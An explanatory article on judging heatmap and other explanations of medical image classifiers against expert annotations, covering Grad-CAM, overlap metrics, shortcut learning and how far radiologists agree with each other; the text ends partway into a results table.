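# Judging explanations of medical image classifiers, and the limits set by expert annotation

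## What is an explanation of a medical image classifier, and what makes it good?

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray or a slice of an MRI scan, and returns a score for each diagnosis on a fixed list. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from many thousands of labelled images rather than following rules that a person wrote. Hospitals can already buy them, and *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 35 AI devices for chest X-rays that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by early 2026. A score alone gives a radiologist little to check, so developers often add an explanation, meaning any output intended to show why the model gave its prediction.

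Suppose a classifier gives one chest X-ray a probability of 82 percent for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that results when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Quite different things could appear next to that number:

- A heatmap (saliency map), which is an overlay that scores each region by its supposed importance to the prediction. Here it might be a red patch over the top of the patient's right lung.
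- Attribute scores. An attribute is a named visual feature that clinicians use in diagnosis, so the display might read "lung edge visible: 0.9; no lung markings beyond the edge: 0.8; heart pushed to one side: 0.1".
- A similar past case. The program displays an earlier X-ray, from a patient with a confirmed pneumothorax, whose internal features lie closest to those of the new image.
- A written rationale, such as "A thin line runs parallel to the right chest wall with no lung markings outside it, consistent with pneumothorax."

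These outputs give different information. The red patch marks a place but doesn't show what in that place mattered. The top of the lung may contain both the visible lung edge and a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. In *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*, Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022) criticize heatmaps in general for showing how much a region affects the output but not why. A sentence can name the lung edge, but it may have nothing to do with the network's computation.

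### From image to heatmap

Medical image classifiers are usually convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each place. Later layers apply filters to the maps from earlier layers, so the patterns grow more complex and the grids coarser. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network that turned an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels into a stack of 7 by 7 grids. Each cell corresponds to a block of the X-ray 32 pixels wide, but its value also depends on pixels well outside that block.

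In the simplest design the network now averages each grid to a single number, multiplies that number by a weight for the class in question, and adds up the results. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of cells in a map, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that ties map $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out a constant, the class score is

$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

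An S-shaped function turns the score into a probability. The right-hand side is the same sum in a different order. Its inner sum gives one cell's share of the score, and the shares of all the cells form a heatmap. This method is class activation mapping (CAM), an older technique that works only for networks with exactly this ending.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, removes the restriction. Where a network has no single weight $w^c_k$, the method substitutes a gradient, the amount by which the score would change if one cell's value rose slightly. It averages the gradients over each map and uses the averages as weights:

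$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

ReLU means "replace negative values with zero", and $y^c$ is the score before its conversion to a probability.

A toy network with two feature maps of four cells each shows the arithmetic. Let

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}10&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\4&6\end{pmatrix},\quad w_1=0.8,\quad w_2=-0.4.$$

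The maps average 3.25 and 2.75, so the score for pneumothorax is 0.8 × 3.25 − 0.4 × 2.75 = 1.5, which converts to the 82 percent above. Raising any cell of the first map by 1 raises the score by 0.2, and raising any cell of the second by 1 lowers it by 0.1, so the Grad-CAM weights are 0.2 and −0.1. The weighted sum of the maps is 2.0 in the upper left cell (0.2 × 10 − 0.1 × 0), 0.3 in the upper right, −0.2 in the lower left and −0.6 in the lower right. ReLU sets the lower two to zero. Stretching the result over the X-ray produces a red patch at the upper left, where the top of the patient's right lung appears.

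Before the ReLU step, the four cells add up to exactly 1.5, so in this toy case the map divides the score exactly among them. In practice, the map is only an approximation when more layers follow the last feature maps, because the gradients then differ from cell to cell and averaging loses these differences. ReLU also hides whatever counted against the diagnosis, here a total of −0.8. Selvaraju and colleagues justify this step by arguing that negative cells probably belong to other classes, which makes sense for a photograph of a cat and a dog, but on an X-ray the hidden cells may be the signs of a healthy lung.

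### Explanations computed afterwards and explanations built in

Grad-CAM is a post-hoc method, meaning that anyone with access to a finished network can run it and the network was never trained to produce explanations. Other heatmap methods are also post-hoc. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* (Bhati, Neha and Amiruzzaman, 2024) describes one of the oldest, which covers patches of the image in turn and records how far the score falls.

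Developers can also train a model to give an explanation along with its diagnosis. A concept bottleneck model first predicts attributes, then derives the diagnosis from them. A prototype model compares the image with stored reference cases or image parts and bases its score on the resemblance. Kayser and colleagues trained networks to write a rationale for each diagnosis, and used the training signal from the text to update the part of the network that processes the image.

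Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against assuming that explanations are faithful because they are built into the model, and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing. They write about language models, but their argument also applies to images, and it seems right. A prototype model may display a small patch as its evidence while the features behind that patch draw on pixels outside it. In Kayser and colleagues' design, the text generator receives the finished prediction as an input and then writes a justification for it. Training may force the network to represent the right evidence somewhere, but that does not show that the diagnosis depended on it. Few researchers test whether explanations are faithful. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, examined 101 papers on prototypes in medical imaging;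 26 offered explicit explanations by case or image part, and only four of those ran such a test.

### Four qualities that come apart

An explanation can be good in at least four ways. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model used. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what an expert would point to or say. Stability is how little it changes when the image changes in ways that should not matter, such as a slight rotation or a lower radiation dose. Usefulness is whether a clinician does the task better or faster with the explanation than without it. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), FDA employees writing in their own name, propose the same four criteria in *Evaluating Explainability*, but call faithfulness "fidelity" and stability "consistency".

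An explanation can be faithful to the model but implausible to an expert. For example, a classifier might learn from a hospital where most patients with a pneumothorax already had a chest drain when they were X-rayed. If its heatmap highlights the drain, a radiologist would call that wrong, since the drain is a consequence of treatment, but the heatmap accurately shows what the flawed model relies on. The drain is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but is not evidence of the disease.

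Shortcuts of this sort are common enough to take seriously. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network that reached an AUROC of 0.940 for pneumothorax on images with drains but only 0.770 on images without. (AUROC is the chance that a random diseased image scores above a random healthy one, so random guessing gives 0.5.) In the paper's own test of MedCLIP, a model pretrained on X-rays and report text, the gap was much smaller, 0.840 against 0.812. A shortcut can also be invisible to a human reader. Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from two hospital systems, where pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of images from one and 1.2 percent from the other. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia, and a network could identify the hospital from the image more than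 99.9 percent of the time.

Suppose the drain-reading classifier is paired with a text generator trained on radiologists' sentences, and the generator writes "thin line parallel to the chest wall, no lung markings beyond". The radiologist looks at the image, finds the line and is satisfied. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because the classifier relied on the drain. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst case when someone acts on the explanation, because it makes a flawed model look sound. Heatmaps can mislead in the same way. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, a map may overlap a lesion because of image structure or preprocessing, regardless of the evidence the model used.

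A heatmap can be stable without being faithful. A program that always paints a red oval over each lung, and turns the ovals when the image turns, is perfectly stable but carries no information about the classifier. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, add that a stable heatmap can also keep highlighting a shortcut. Instability is more of a warning sign. When Lago and colleagues varied the radiation dose and rotation of synthetic mammograms, the heatmaps from two common methods shifted noticeably while the detector's accuracy held steady. Even this does not quite prove the heatmaps unfaithful, since a network could reach the same answer from different evidence, and a faithful map would then have to move.

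A thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg, adapted here to X-rays, shows how an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Suppose the heatmap falls on the lungs whenever the classifier is right and on the black border of the image whenever it is wrong, regardless of what the classifier used. Clinicians would learn to ignore predictions with a border heatmap, and their accuracy would rise, because the heatmap would work as a confidence score. Conversely, a full printout of the network's arithmetic would be perfectly faithful but no help to clinicians.

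Lago and colleagues recommend testing in a fixed order: stability, plausibility, faithfulness, and finally usefulness, which requires clinicians' time. This order saves money, but a developer who treats each step as a filter would reject the heatmap on the chest drain as implausible without testing whether it is faithful, and so miss the chance to expose the shortcut.

### No record of the model's reasons

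A biopsy or a later scan can show whether a nodule was cancer, so a developer can count a diagnostic model's errors against the result. Explanations have no comparable answer to check against. A network's owner can print every weight and intermediate value, but there is no reliable way to translate those numbers into reasons a person could read. If there were, Grad-CAM would be unnecessary. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection and that, for similar reasons, nobody can collect correct answers for it. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models*, still find no universally accepted standard for deciding whether an explanation is faithful or clinically meaningful.

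A radiologist who outlines the edge of a collapsed lung provides evidence about the patient, but has no special access to which pixels the network relied on. So when a heatmap and an outline disagree, the cause is ambiguous. The model may have used the wrong evidence and the heatmap reported this correctly, the model may have used the right evidence and the heatmap misrepresented it, or the outline may have been too narrow and the model found a real sign elsewhere. Agreement is ambiguous too, as the rationale for the drain-reading classifier showed.

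Any explanation is simpler than the model it describes and must lose something, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail a strict yes-or-no test eventually. They ask instead for measures of how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input.

### Diagnosis labels and explanation labels

To train an ordinary classifier, developers need diagnosis labels, which record whether each image shows a disease. For chest X-rays, these labels are easy to get because software can extract them from reports that hospitals already have. The US National Institutes of Health released 112,120 chest X-rays that had been labelled for 14 diseases in this way. For another hospital's images, Zech and colleagues labelled 405 reports by hand and trained a program on them to label the rest.

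An explanation label records an expert's reason for a diagnosis as an outlined region, a set of attribute ratings or a written rationale. For lung nodules, experts rate features such as roundness, sharpness of the margin and spiculation (spikes radiating from the nodule). Gallée, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found these labels so scarce that they generated artificial nodules with known attributes instead, in *FunnyNodules*. The labels in *PadChest-GR* (2024), a chest X-ray dataset, are boxes that radiologists drew around the finding described in each report sentence, with two radiologists for every finding.

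Researchers disagree about how fully radiology reports give the reasons for a diagnosis. Kayser and colleagues hold that radiologists typically explain their findings in reports. They searched 227,827 reports for phrases such as "compatible with" and for pairs of findings in which one normally counts as evidence for the other, such as consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) and pneumonia. This produced 38,003 pairs of an image and a rationale, about one for every six reports. An author checked 100 of the pairs and found 92 correct. Reports contain more explanations than this, because the filters also discarded those that relied on the patient's history. Sharma and colleagues, who recorded radiologists thinking aloud, find that standard reports typically leave out the steps of the reasoning, the radiologist's doubts and the exact location in the image.

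The extracted rationales suggest that Sharma and colleagues are closer to the truth. *WeNLEX* (2026) reports that around 77 percent of them cite "lung opacity" as the evidence. That term covers almost any abnormally pale area in the lung, so it doesn't specify which feature of the area pointed to pneumonia rather than, say, a partly collapsed lung.

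## How closely do heatmaps match what experts mark?

An outline around the visible signs of a disease is an easy explanation label to compare with a heatmap, because both are regions of the same image. The comparison measures the heatmap's plausibility. Many developers skip it and show a few convincing heatmaps instead, which can mislead readers. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* describes Grad-CAM heatmaps that sit precisely on clusters of abnormal cells and presents them as compelling evidence that the classifier learned real signs of cancer, but it also reports an average overlap with pathologists' outlines of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

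### From a heatmap to a number

A heatmap gives every pixel a value, whereas an outline only separates inside from outside. To compare the two, a program counts every pixel above a chosen threshold as marked. The toy heatmap from the previous section had the value 2.0 in the upper left quarter of the image, 0.3 in the upper right and zero below. A threshold at half the maximum marks only the upper left quarter, but one at a tenth of the maximum marks the whole upper half.

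Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. With $H$ for the marked part of the heatmap and $E$ for the expert's region,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap E|}{|H \cup E|}.$$

If the radiologist's outline fills the left half of the upper left quarter, an eighth of the image, the same heatmap gets an IoU of 0.5 at the higher threshold and 0.25 at the lower one. Researchers therefore often set the threshold with a rule such as Otsu's method, which separates bright pixels from dark ones by maximizing the variance between the two groups. Here it would select the upper left quarter.

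The hit rate, or pointing game, is the share of images in which the heatmap's highest point falls inside the expert's region. It needs no threshold and is easier to satisfy, since one well-placed point is enough, but it ignores the rest of the map. It also favours large findings, because a point chosen at random has a 30 percent chance of landing inside a region that covers 30 percent of the image.

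The same error in position lowers IoU more for a small lesion than for a large one. If a lesion fills a square of 10 by 10 pixels and the heatmap marks a square of the same size, shifted 2 pixels sideways, the squares share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so the IoU is 0.67. For a lesion of 40 by 40 pixels, the same shift leaves 1,520 shared pixels out of 1,680, and the IoU is 0.90. Heatmaps usually get the size wrong as well. A region that contains the whole lesion but has four times its area scores 0.25, even if it is perfectly centred.

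### The CheXlocalize benchmark

Saporta, Gui and colleagues set the pattern for this kind of test in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). They took 668 X-rays of 500 patients from the test set of CheXpert, a large public collection, and chose ten findings, including an enlarged heart, lung lesions, pneumothorax and support devices (tubes, catheters and pacemakers). Two radiologists outlined every finding present, and their outlines served as the reference. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings and marked the single most representative point of each.

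This second set of outlines is the human benchmark. Experts draw boundaries differently, so a perfect IoU is not a realistic target. Even the benchmark radiologists' highest average IoU for any finding was 0.720, for the enlarged heart. A fair test of a heatmap is whether it matches the reference as well as another radiologist would. Saporta and colleagues released part of the outlines as the CheXlocalize dataset. Researchers have since also used it to audit vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text.

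The team tested seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM and a technique that covers patches of the image in turn, and applied the main ones to three kinds of convolutional network. They set thresholds with Otsu's method. Tuning the thresholds on separate images instead did not significantly change the comparison with radiologists. Grad-CAM on the DenseNet121 network generally did best, so the main results compare this combination with the human benchmark.

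Averaged over the ten findings, the heatmaps' IoU was 24.0 percent below the radiologists' and their hit rate was 29.4 percent below. Lung lesions had the largest gaps, 76.2 percent in IoU and 65.9 percent in hit rate. The heatmaps had a significantly lower IoU on five findings but a significantly higher one on two, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation. For consolidation, their IoU was 128.1 percent higher than the radiologists'. Since IoU cannot exceed 1, the radiologists' own IoU must have been below 0.44. A broad patch may score well when two experts disagree about where a hazy area ends. On hit rate, the heatmaps did significantly worse on seven findings and significantly better on none.

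The most surprising result, for support devices, shows that good classification doesn't guarantee a good heatmap. The classifier detected these devices almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the heatmaps had an IoU of only 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.355. The radiologists located the devices more than 90 percent of the time.

The size and shape of the outlined area explain part of the pattern. A linear regression predicted an IoU 0.566 higher for the largest areas than for the smallest, and 0.425 lower for the most elongated shapes than for the most compact. Irregular outlines also went with lower scores. Saporta and colleagues suspect the coarse grid behind each heatmap. Their Grad-CAM maps had 14 by 14 cells, stretched over X-rays about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell is about 140 pixels wide, which is too coarse to trace a catheter.

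Retinal lesions are even smaller. Verma and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with expert outlines on 49 photographs that their model had correctly classified as diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes. For all lesion types together, the IoU was 0.068 and the hit rate was 12 percent. For microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, the IoU was 0.013 and the heatmap's highest point fell outside the expert outlines in every image.

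On chest X-rays, heatmaps from newer classifiers still match expert marks less well than radiologists do. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on 520 findings from the CheXlocalize benchmark. Grad-CAM had a hit rate of 0.575 on a DenseNet121 and 0.381 on a vision transformer, a newer design that splits the image into patches that all exchange information with one another. Radiologists scored 0.888. The kind of finding mattered more than the network. On the DenseNet, the heatmap's highest point fell inside the expert's box for 96.4 percent of enlarged hearts at the NIH, but for 5.3 percent of pleural thickenings (a thickened lining of the lung) at two hospitals in Hanoi.

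Comparing a heatmap with a human benchmark doesn't show how much better it is than an uninformative map, which can score surprisingly well. For *CLARiTy* (2025), a radiologist listed the parts of the chest where each finding can occur, and a program outlined those parts on every X-ray. The masks cover 26 percent of the image on average and hold no information about where the patient's disease is. They still overlapped experts' boxes with a mean IoU of 0.19, though only 0.02 for nodules. *AtomEx* (2026) compares several heatmap methods on CheXlocalize with a plain box in the centre of the image. For pleural effusion, fluid around the lung, the better methods reached an IoU of 0.21 to 0.25, which was 2.5 to 3 times the box's score. For edema, fluid in the lungs, the box alone scored 0.235, and the paper's own method was not measurably better at 0.251. Whether an IoU near 0.2 reflects real localization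 therefore depends on the finding.

### Which images count

Saporta and colleagues computed their main scores only on true positives, images in which the finding was present and the model had reported it. The benchmark radiologists knew which findings to outline, so it would be unfair to penalize the heatmap for a finding that the classifier had missed. However, this means the scores leave out the model's errors, which are the cases where a clinician most needs a warning. A false alarm on a healthy X-ray also has a heatmap, but no outline to compare it with.

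The choice can also raise or lower the score. When Chapagai and colleagues restricted their CheXpert images to findings that the model had flagged, the DenseNet's hit rate rose from 0.541 to 0.687, as one would expect if correct predictions depend on the lesion, but the vision transformer's fell from 0.368 to 0.151.

Saporta and colleagues used all images to test whether more confident predictions come with better heatmaps. They found a modest rank correlation of 0.285 between the model's probability and the IoU. But for this analysis they blanked the heatmap wherever the probability fell below a cut-off, so every missed finding had both a low probability and an IoU of zero. Some of the correlation must come from that rule. Among true positives, higher confidence was associated with a better hit rate for only four of the ten findings.

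### A fault in the model or in the heatmap?

A low score can come from a sound model with a poor heatmap method, a flawed model with a good method, or a flawed model with a poor method. Saporta and colleagues could not tell these apart from their data. They worried most about the first, which could lead a hospital to reject a working model because of a bad heatmap. They advised against using heatmaps to judge whether a model uses the right part of the image.

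When two methods explain the same network, any difference in their scores must come from the methods. On MRI scans of brain tumours, *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) reports an IoU of 0.157 for Grad-CAM and 0.259 for Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights each location separately instead of averaging over the map. *DD-CAM* (2026) introduces a method that keeps only a minimal set of feature maps sufficient to preserve the model's decision. Its IoU with radiologists' boxes on NIH chest X-rays was 0.263, 4.4 times Grad-CAM's. Grad-CAM's lower scores are therefore at least partly due to the method itself, although a higher score doesn't make the other methods more faithful to the network.

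Chapagai and colleagues found that a vision transformer classified the NIH images nearly as well as the DenseNet (AUROC 0.837 against 0.847), but its Grad-CAM heatmaps were far worse. They also ran LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate the importance of regions in other ways, and measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest. For the transformer, LIME and SHAP largely agreed with each other on this measure, but hardly at all with Grad-CAM. The simplest explanation is that Grad-CAM suits transformers badly, and the team used LIME and SHAP as their reference for that network.

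Some diseases may be hard to mark with an outline. Ophthalmologists look for glaucoma partly by comparing the width of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the width of the hollow at its centre. In *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023) applied nine heatmap methods to 20 networks trained for this diagnosis. The areas marked as most important were often the background around the disc and its left and right sectors, which generally disagrees with medical criteria. They conclude that heatmaps may be of little use here. But a ratio of two widths has no single location, so even a network that measured it correctly might produce a heatmap that looks wrong.

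### Skin photographs

Saporta and colleagues mainly varied the heatmap method, whereas Jalaboi, Winther and Galimzianova (2023), in *Dermatological Diagnosis Explainability Benchmark for Convolutional Neural Networks*, used Grad-CAM throughout and varied the network. Their dataset, DermXDB, has 524 photographs of six skin conditions, including acne, psoriasis and vitiligo. Eight dermatologists diagnosed the conditions and outlined the features behind each diagnosis, such as scales or pustules. The team took 11 networks already trained on other skin images, trained them further on about half of the photographs, and tested them on the rest.

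They avoided the threshold altogether. With $G_p$ for the heatmap's value at pixel $p$ and $E_p$ for the value of the dermatologists' combined map, both between 0 and 1, their overlap score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\sum_p \min(G_p, E_p)}{\sum_p G_p + \sum_p E_p}.$$

The networks' F1 scores were between 0.35 and 0.46. Dermatologists, each measured against the combined outlines of the other seven, averaged 0.66. For any one image, IoU = F1/(2 − F1), which is lower than F1 except at 0 and 1. These scores therefore correspond roughly to an IoU of 0.21 to 0.30 for the networks and 0.49 for the dermatologists, so the shortfall on skin is similar in size to that on chest X-rays.

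Here too, a network's skill at diagnosis did not reliably predict how much its heatmaps overlapped with the experts' marks. Xception did well on both, but NASNetMobile had the second-highest overlap, 0.44, and the worst score of all 11 networks at recognizing acne. ResNet50 recognized acne well but tied for the lowest overlap.

For features less than a centimetre across, such as blackheads, most networks had higher sensitivity (the share of an expert's region that the heatmap covers) than the average dermatologist. This seems to contradict the X-ray findings. The networks probably scored well because sensitivity carries no penalty for marking too much, so a patch over the whole cheek counts as covering every blackhead on it.

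All the networks correctly diagnosed one photograph as vitiligo, but the heatmaps for four of them fell on the photograph's watermark, so those four seem to have used it as a shortcut. Jalaboi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the networks had memorized quirks of the training images.

### Scans with many slices

On CT and MRI scans, a heatmap must highlight the right slice of the body as well as the lesion within it. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues, 2025) compared two classifiers on scans of the breast, lung and knee. One was a three-dimensional ResNet, a standard convolutional network, with Grad-CAM heatmaps. The other, the paper's own design, processes each slice separately and then combines the slices with a transformer. It needs no Grad-CAM, because a transformer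 computes attention weights, which set how much each slice and each patch contributes to the next step. Multiplying the slice weights by the patch weights gives a heatmap.

A radiologist with five years of experience judged 50 randomly chosen heatmaps per model and body part, without knowing which model had produced them. The radiologist assessed whether each heatmap highlighted the slice or slices with the lesion, and whether it pointed to the lesion's core.

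| Scan | ResNet, right slice | ResNet, lesion core | Slice transformer, right slice | Slice transformer, lesion core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 23 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Lung CT | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Knee MRI | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

Altogether, 37 of the 150 ResNet heatmaps marked the right slice and none marked the core of the lesion, although the ResNet classified lung nodules with an AUROC of 0.92. With the transformer, 136 heatmaps marked the right slice and 57 marked the core. The model and the heatmap method changed together, so the improvement could come from either. It was also limited in the knee results, where the transformer's heatmaps nearly always marked the slice with the torn cartilage but almost never marked the tear.

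These are one person's judgments, and Müller-Franzes and colleagues say they lacked the resources for more readers or for the outlines of every lesion needed to compute an IoU. Ratings by eye also depend heavily on the wording of the question. When clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps of correctly classified chest X-rays for *PulmoX-Net*, they found "complete or partial" correspondence with the expected region in 95 percent. A wide patch that only touches the edge of the abnormality can meet that standard, but it would fail if clinicians were asked whether the heatmap marked the lesion's core.

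### A lung CT study with far higher overlap

By contrast, *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean IoU of 0.72 between Grad-CAM heatmaps and radiologists' outlines of lung tumours, and a hit rate of 0.91. That IoU equals the best average that the benchmark radiologists in CheXlocalize reached on any finding, and it is about ten times what Verma and colleagues measured on the retina.

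The task accounts for some of the difference. A tumour is usually one compact object, and a CT slice shows it without the ribs and heart that overlap it on an X-ray. The model also received single slices, so it didn't have to find the relevant one in a scan. Its networks have only about three convolutional layers, so each cell of the heatmap should depend mostly on nearby pixels, unlike in a deep network.

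These advantages may not be enough to explain an average IoU of 0.72. Nady and colleagues shrank every slice to 128 by 128 pixels. A chest CT slice typically spans about 35 centimetres, so each pixel would be nearly 3 millimetres wide and a 1-centimetre nodule would be about 4 pixels wide. Shifting a square of that size by one pixel cuts the IoU to 0.60. To average 0.72, either most of the tumours would have to be large or the heatmaps would have to be accurate to a fraction of a pixel, which would be difficult because pooling makes the network's grid coarser than the image.

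The design leaves other explanations open. The 912 test slices came from only 24 patients, 38 from each, and half were from patients without cancer. The overlap figure therefore rests on about a dozen people with tumours, and neighbouring slices of one tumour look much alike. Every slice from a cancer patient was labelled "cancer", whether or not the tumour was visible on it. Slices without a tumour have no outline, and the study does not explain how they were counted in the average over all 912. If each slice from a patient without cancer counted as a perfect match, the other half would need an average IoU of only 0.44 to produce 0.72. The small reported spread of 0.08 is evidence against this if it describes individual images.

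Nady and colleagues also do not state the heatmap threshold or explain how the radiologists drew the outlines. Three radiologists reviewed the scans in a program that displayed the heatmap beside the image, to test whether heatmaps improved their reading. If they drew the outlines in the same sessions, the heatmaps could have influenced where they drew them. In CheXlocalize, the radiologists worked from the X-rays and the list of findings, which ruled out this influence. Until someone repeats the lung CT measurement with a stated threshold and outlines drawn before the radiologists see the heatmaps, 0.72 is weak evidence that Grad-CAM can trace a tumour.

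## How far do experts agree with each other?

Suppose two radiologists outline the same hazy patch of lung and their outlines have an IoU of 0.43. A heatmap that reproduces the first outline scores 1 if the first radiologist supplied the reference, but 0.43 if the second did. Disagreement between experts therefore limits every score computed against their markings, and nobody can measure that limit when only one expert marks each image. The CheXlocalize team recruited a second group of radiologists to measure it, but a second reading doubles the work, and many datasets don't include one.

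### Agreement beyond chance

For yes-or-no answers, the obvious measure is the share of images on which two experts agree. This can mislead, because two people who guess will also agree on some images. Suppose two radiologists check 100 X-rays for a pneumothorax:

| | B: present | B: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: present** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **A: absent** | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

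They agree on 80 images. But each radiologist answers "present" 30 percent of the time, so if their answers were unrelated they would still agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58 percent. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} = 0.52.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

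Kappa also depends on how common the finding is. If the radiologists still disagreed on 20 images but both reported a pneumothorax on only 2, chance agreement would rise to 79 percent and kappa would fall to 0.05. Two variants used below are weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between "absent" and "present" as worse than one between "absent" and "uncertain", and Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two readers.

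### Regions

In *CheXTemporal*, Prakash, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked radiologists to compare an earlier and a later chest X-ray of the same patient and draw boxes around a given finding on both. For 497 cases, another radiologist repeated the task without seeing the first set of boxes. The mean IoU between the two sets of boxes was 0.431 on the earlier X-rays and 0.427 on the later ones. About 70 percent of the matched boxes reached an IoU of 0.3, but only 39 percent reached 0.5.

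Tests of object detectors often count a box as correct only if its IoU with the reference is at least 0.5. By that rule, 61 percent of one radiologist's boxes would fail when compared with the other's. A model that located findings exactly as one radiologist does would score 39 percent against the other and appear to perform poorly.

A modest difference in box size can produce an IoU of about 0.43. If two boxes share a centre and one is 1.5 times as wide and as high as the other, their IoU is 0.44. The instructions also allowed a general box around fine-grained disease, so some looseness was expected. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the radiologists consistently marked the same region and differed about its extent. That seems right for most boxes, but perhaps not for the 30 percent with an IoU below 0.3. If one box contains the other, it must have more than three times the area for the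 IoU to be that low, so some of these pairs probably mark different places.

Agreement was highest for an enlarged heart, with an IoU of about 0.70, and fell to about 0.31 for consolidation on the earlier X-rays and pneumothorax on the later ones. A single pass mark for all findings would be easy to meet for an enlarged heart and nearly impossible for a pneumothorax.

Experts disagree about regions on CT scans too. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) measures agreement on lung nodules in LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans that four radiologists read. It uses a form of Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The mean was 0.37, and scores varied widely between scans.

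### Findings

Experts also disagree about whether a finding is present. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, had two consultant radiologists label 650 X-rays from Cambridge without the patients' histories. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.67 for pleural effusion but only 0.15 for atelectasis. When the same radiologists labelled the written reports for these X-rays, kappa was between 0.80 and 0.94, so carelessness is unlikely to explain their disagreement about the images.

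Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*. Kappa between individual radiologists and the majority vote was 0.622, which they describe as substantial agreement. They recruited 17 chest radiologists from ten institutions. A language model extracted a list of findings from each report, then three radiologists looked at each of 1,000 X-rays and said whether they agreed with the whole list.

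The kappa of 0.622 between individual radiologists and the majority overstates how far the radiologists agree with each other, because each radiologist's own vote is part of the majority. Three people tossing coins would each match their own majority 75 percent of the time, for a kappa of 0.5. When three radiologists split two to one, one of the three differs from the majority but two of the three pairs disagree, so pairs disagree twice as often as individuals differ from the majority. If individual radiologists accepted the lists about as often as the majority did, the kappa between two radiologists would be only about 0.24.

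For single findings, radiologists' agreement with the majority ranged from a kappa of 0.809 for hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushing up into the chest) to 0.484 for airspace opacity. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. All the radiologists had started from the same suggested list, which probably made their answers more similar.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, avoid this circularity. Five radiologists had labelled each of 500 CheXpert X-rays, and three others had read the same images independently. Elangovan and colleagues grouped the images by how the five had voted, then scored the other three radiologists and several AI models against the majority. The models included Gemini 3, an older Google model. The table gives the three radiologists' average accuracy and Gemini 3's accuracy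 for two findings.

| Vote of the five | Enlarged heart: images | Radiologists | Gemini 3 | Support devices: images | Radiologists | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 142 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 4 to 1 | 196 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 105 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
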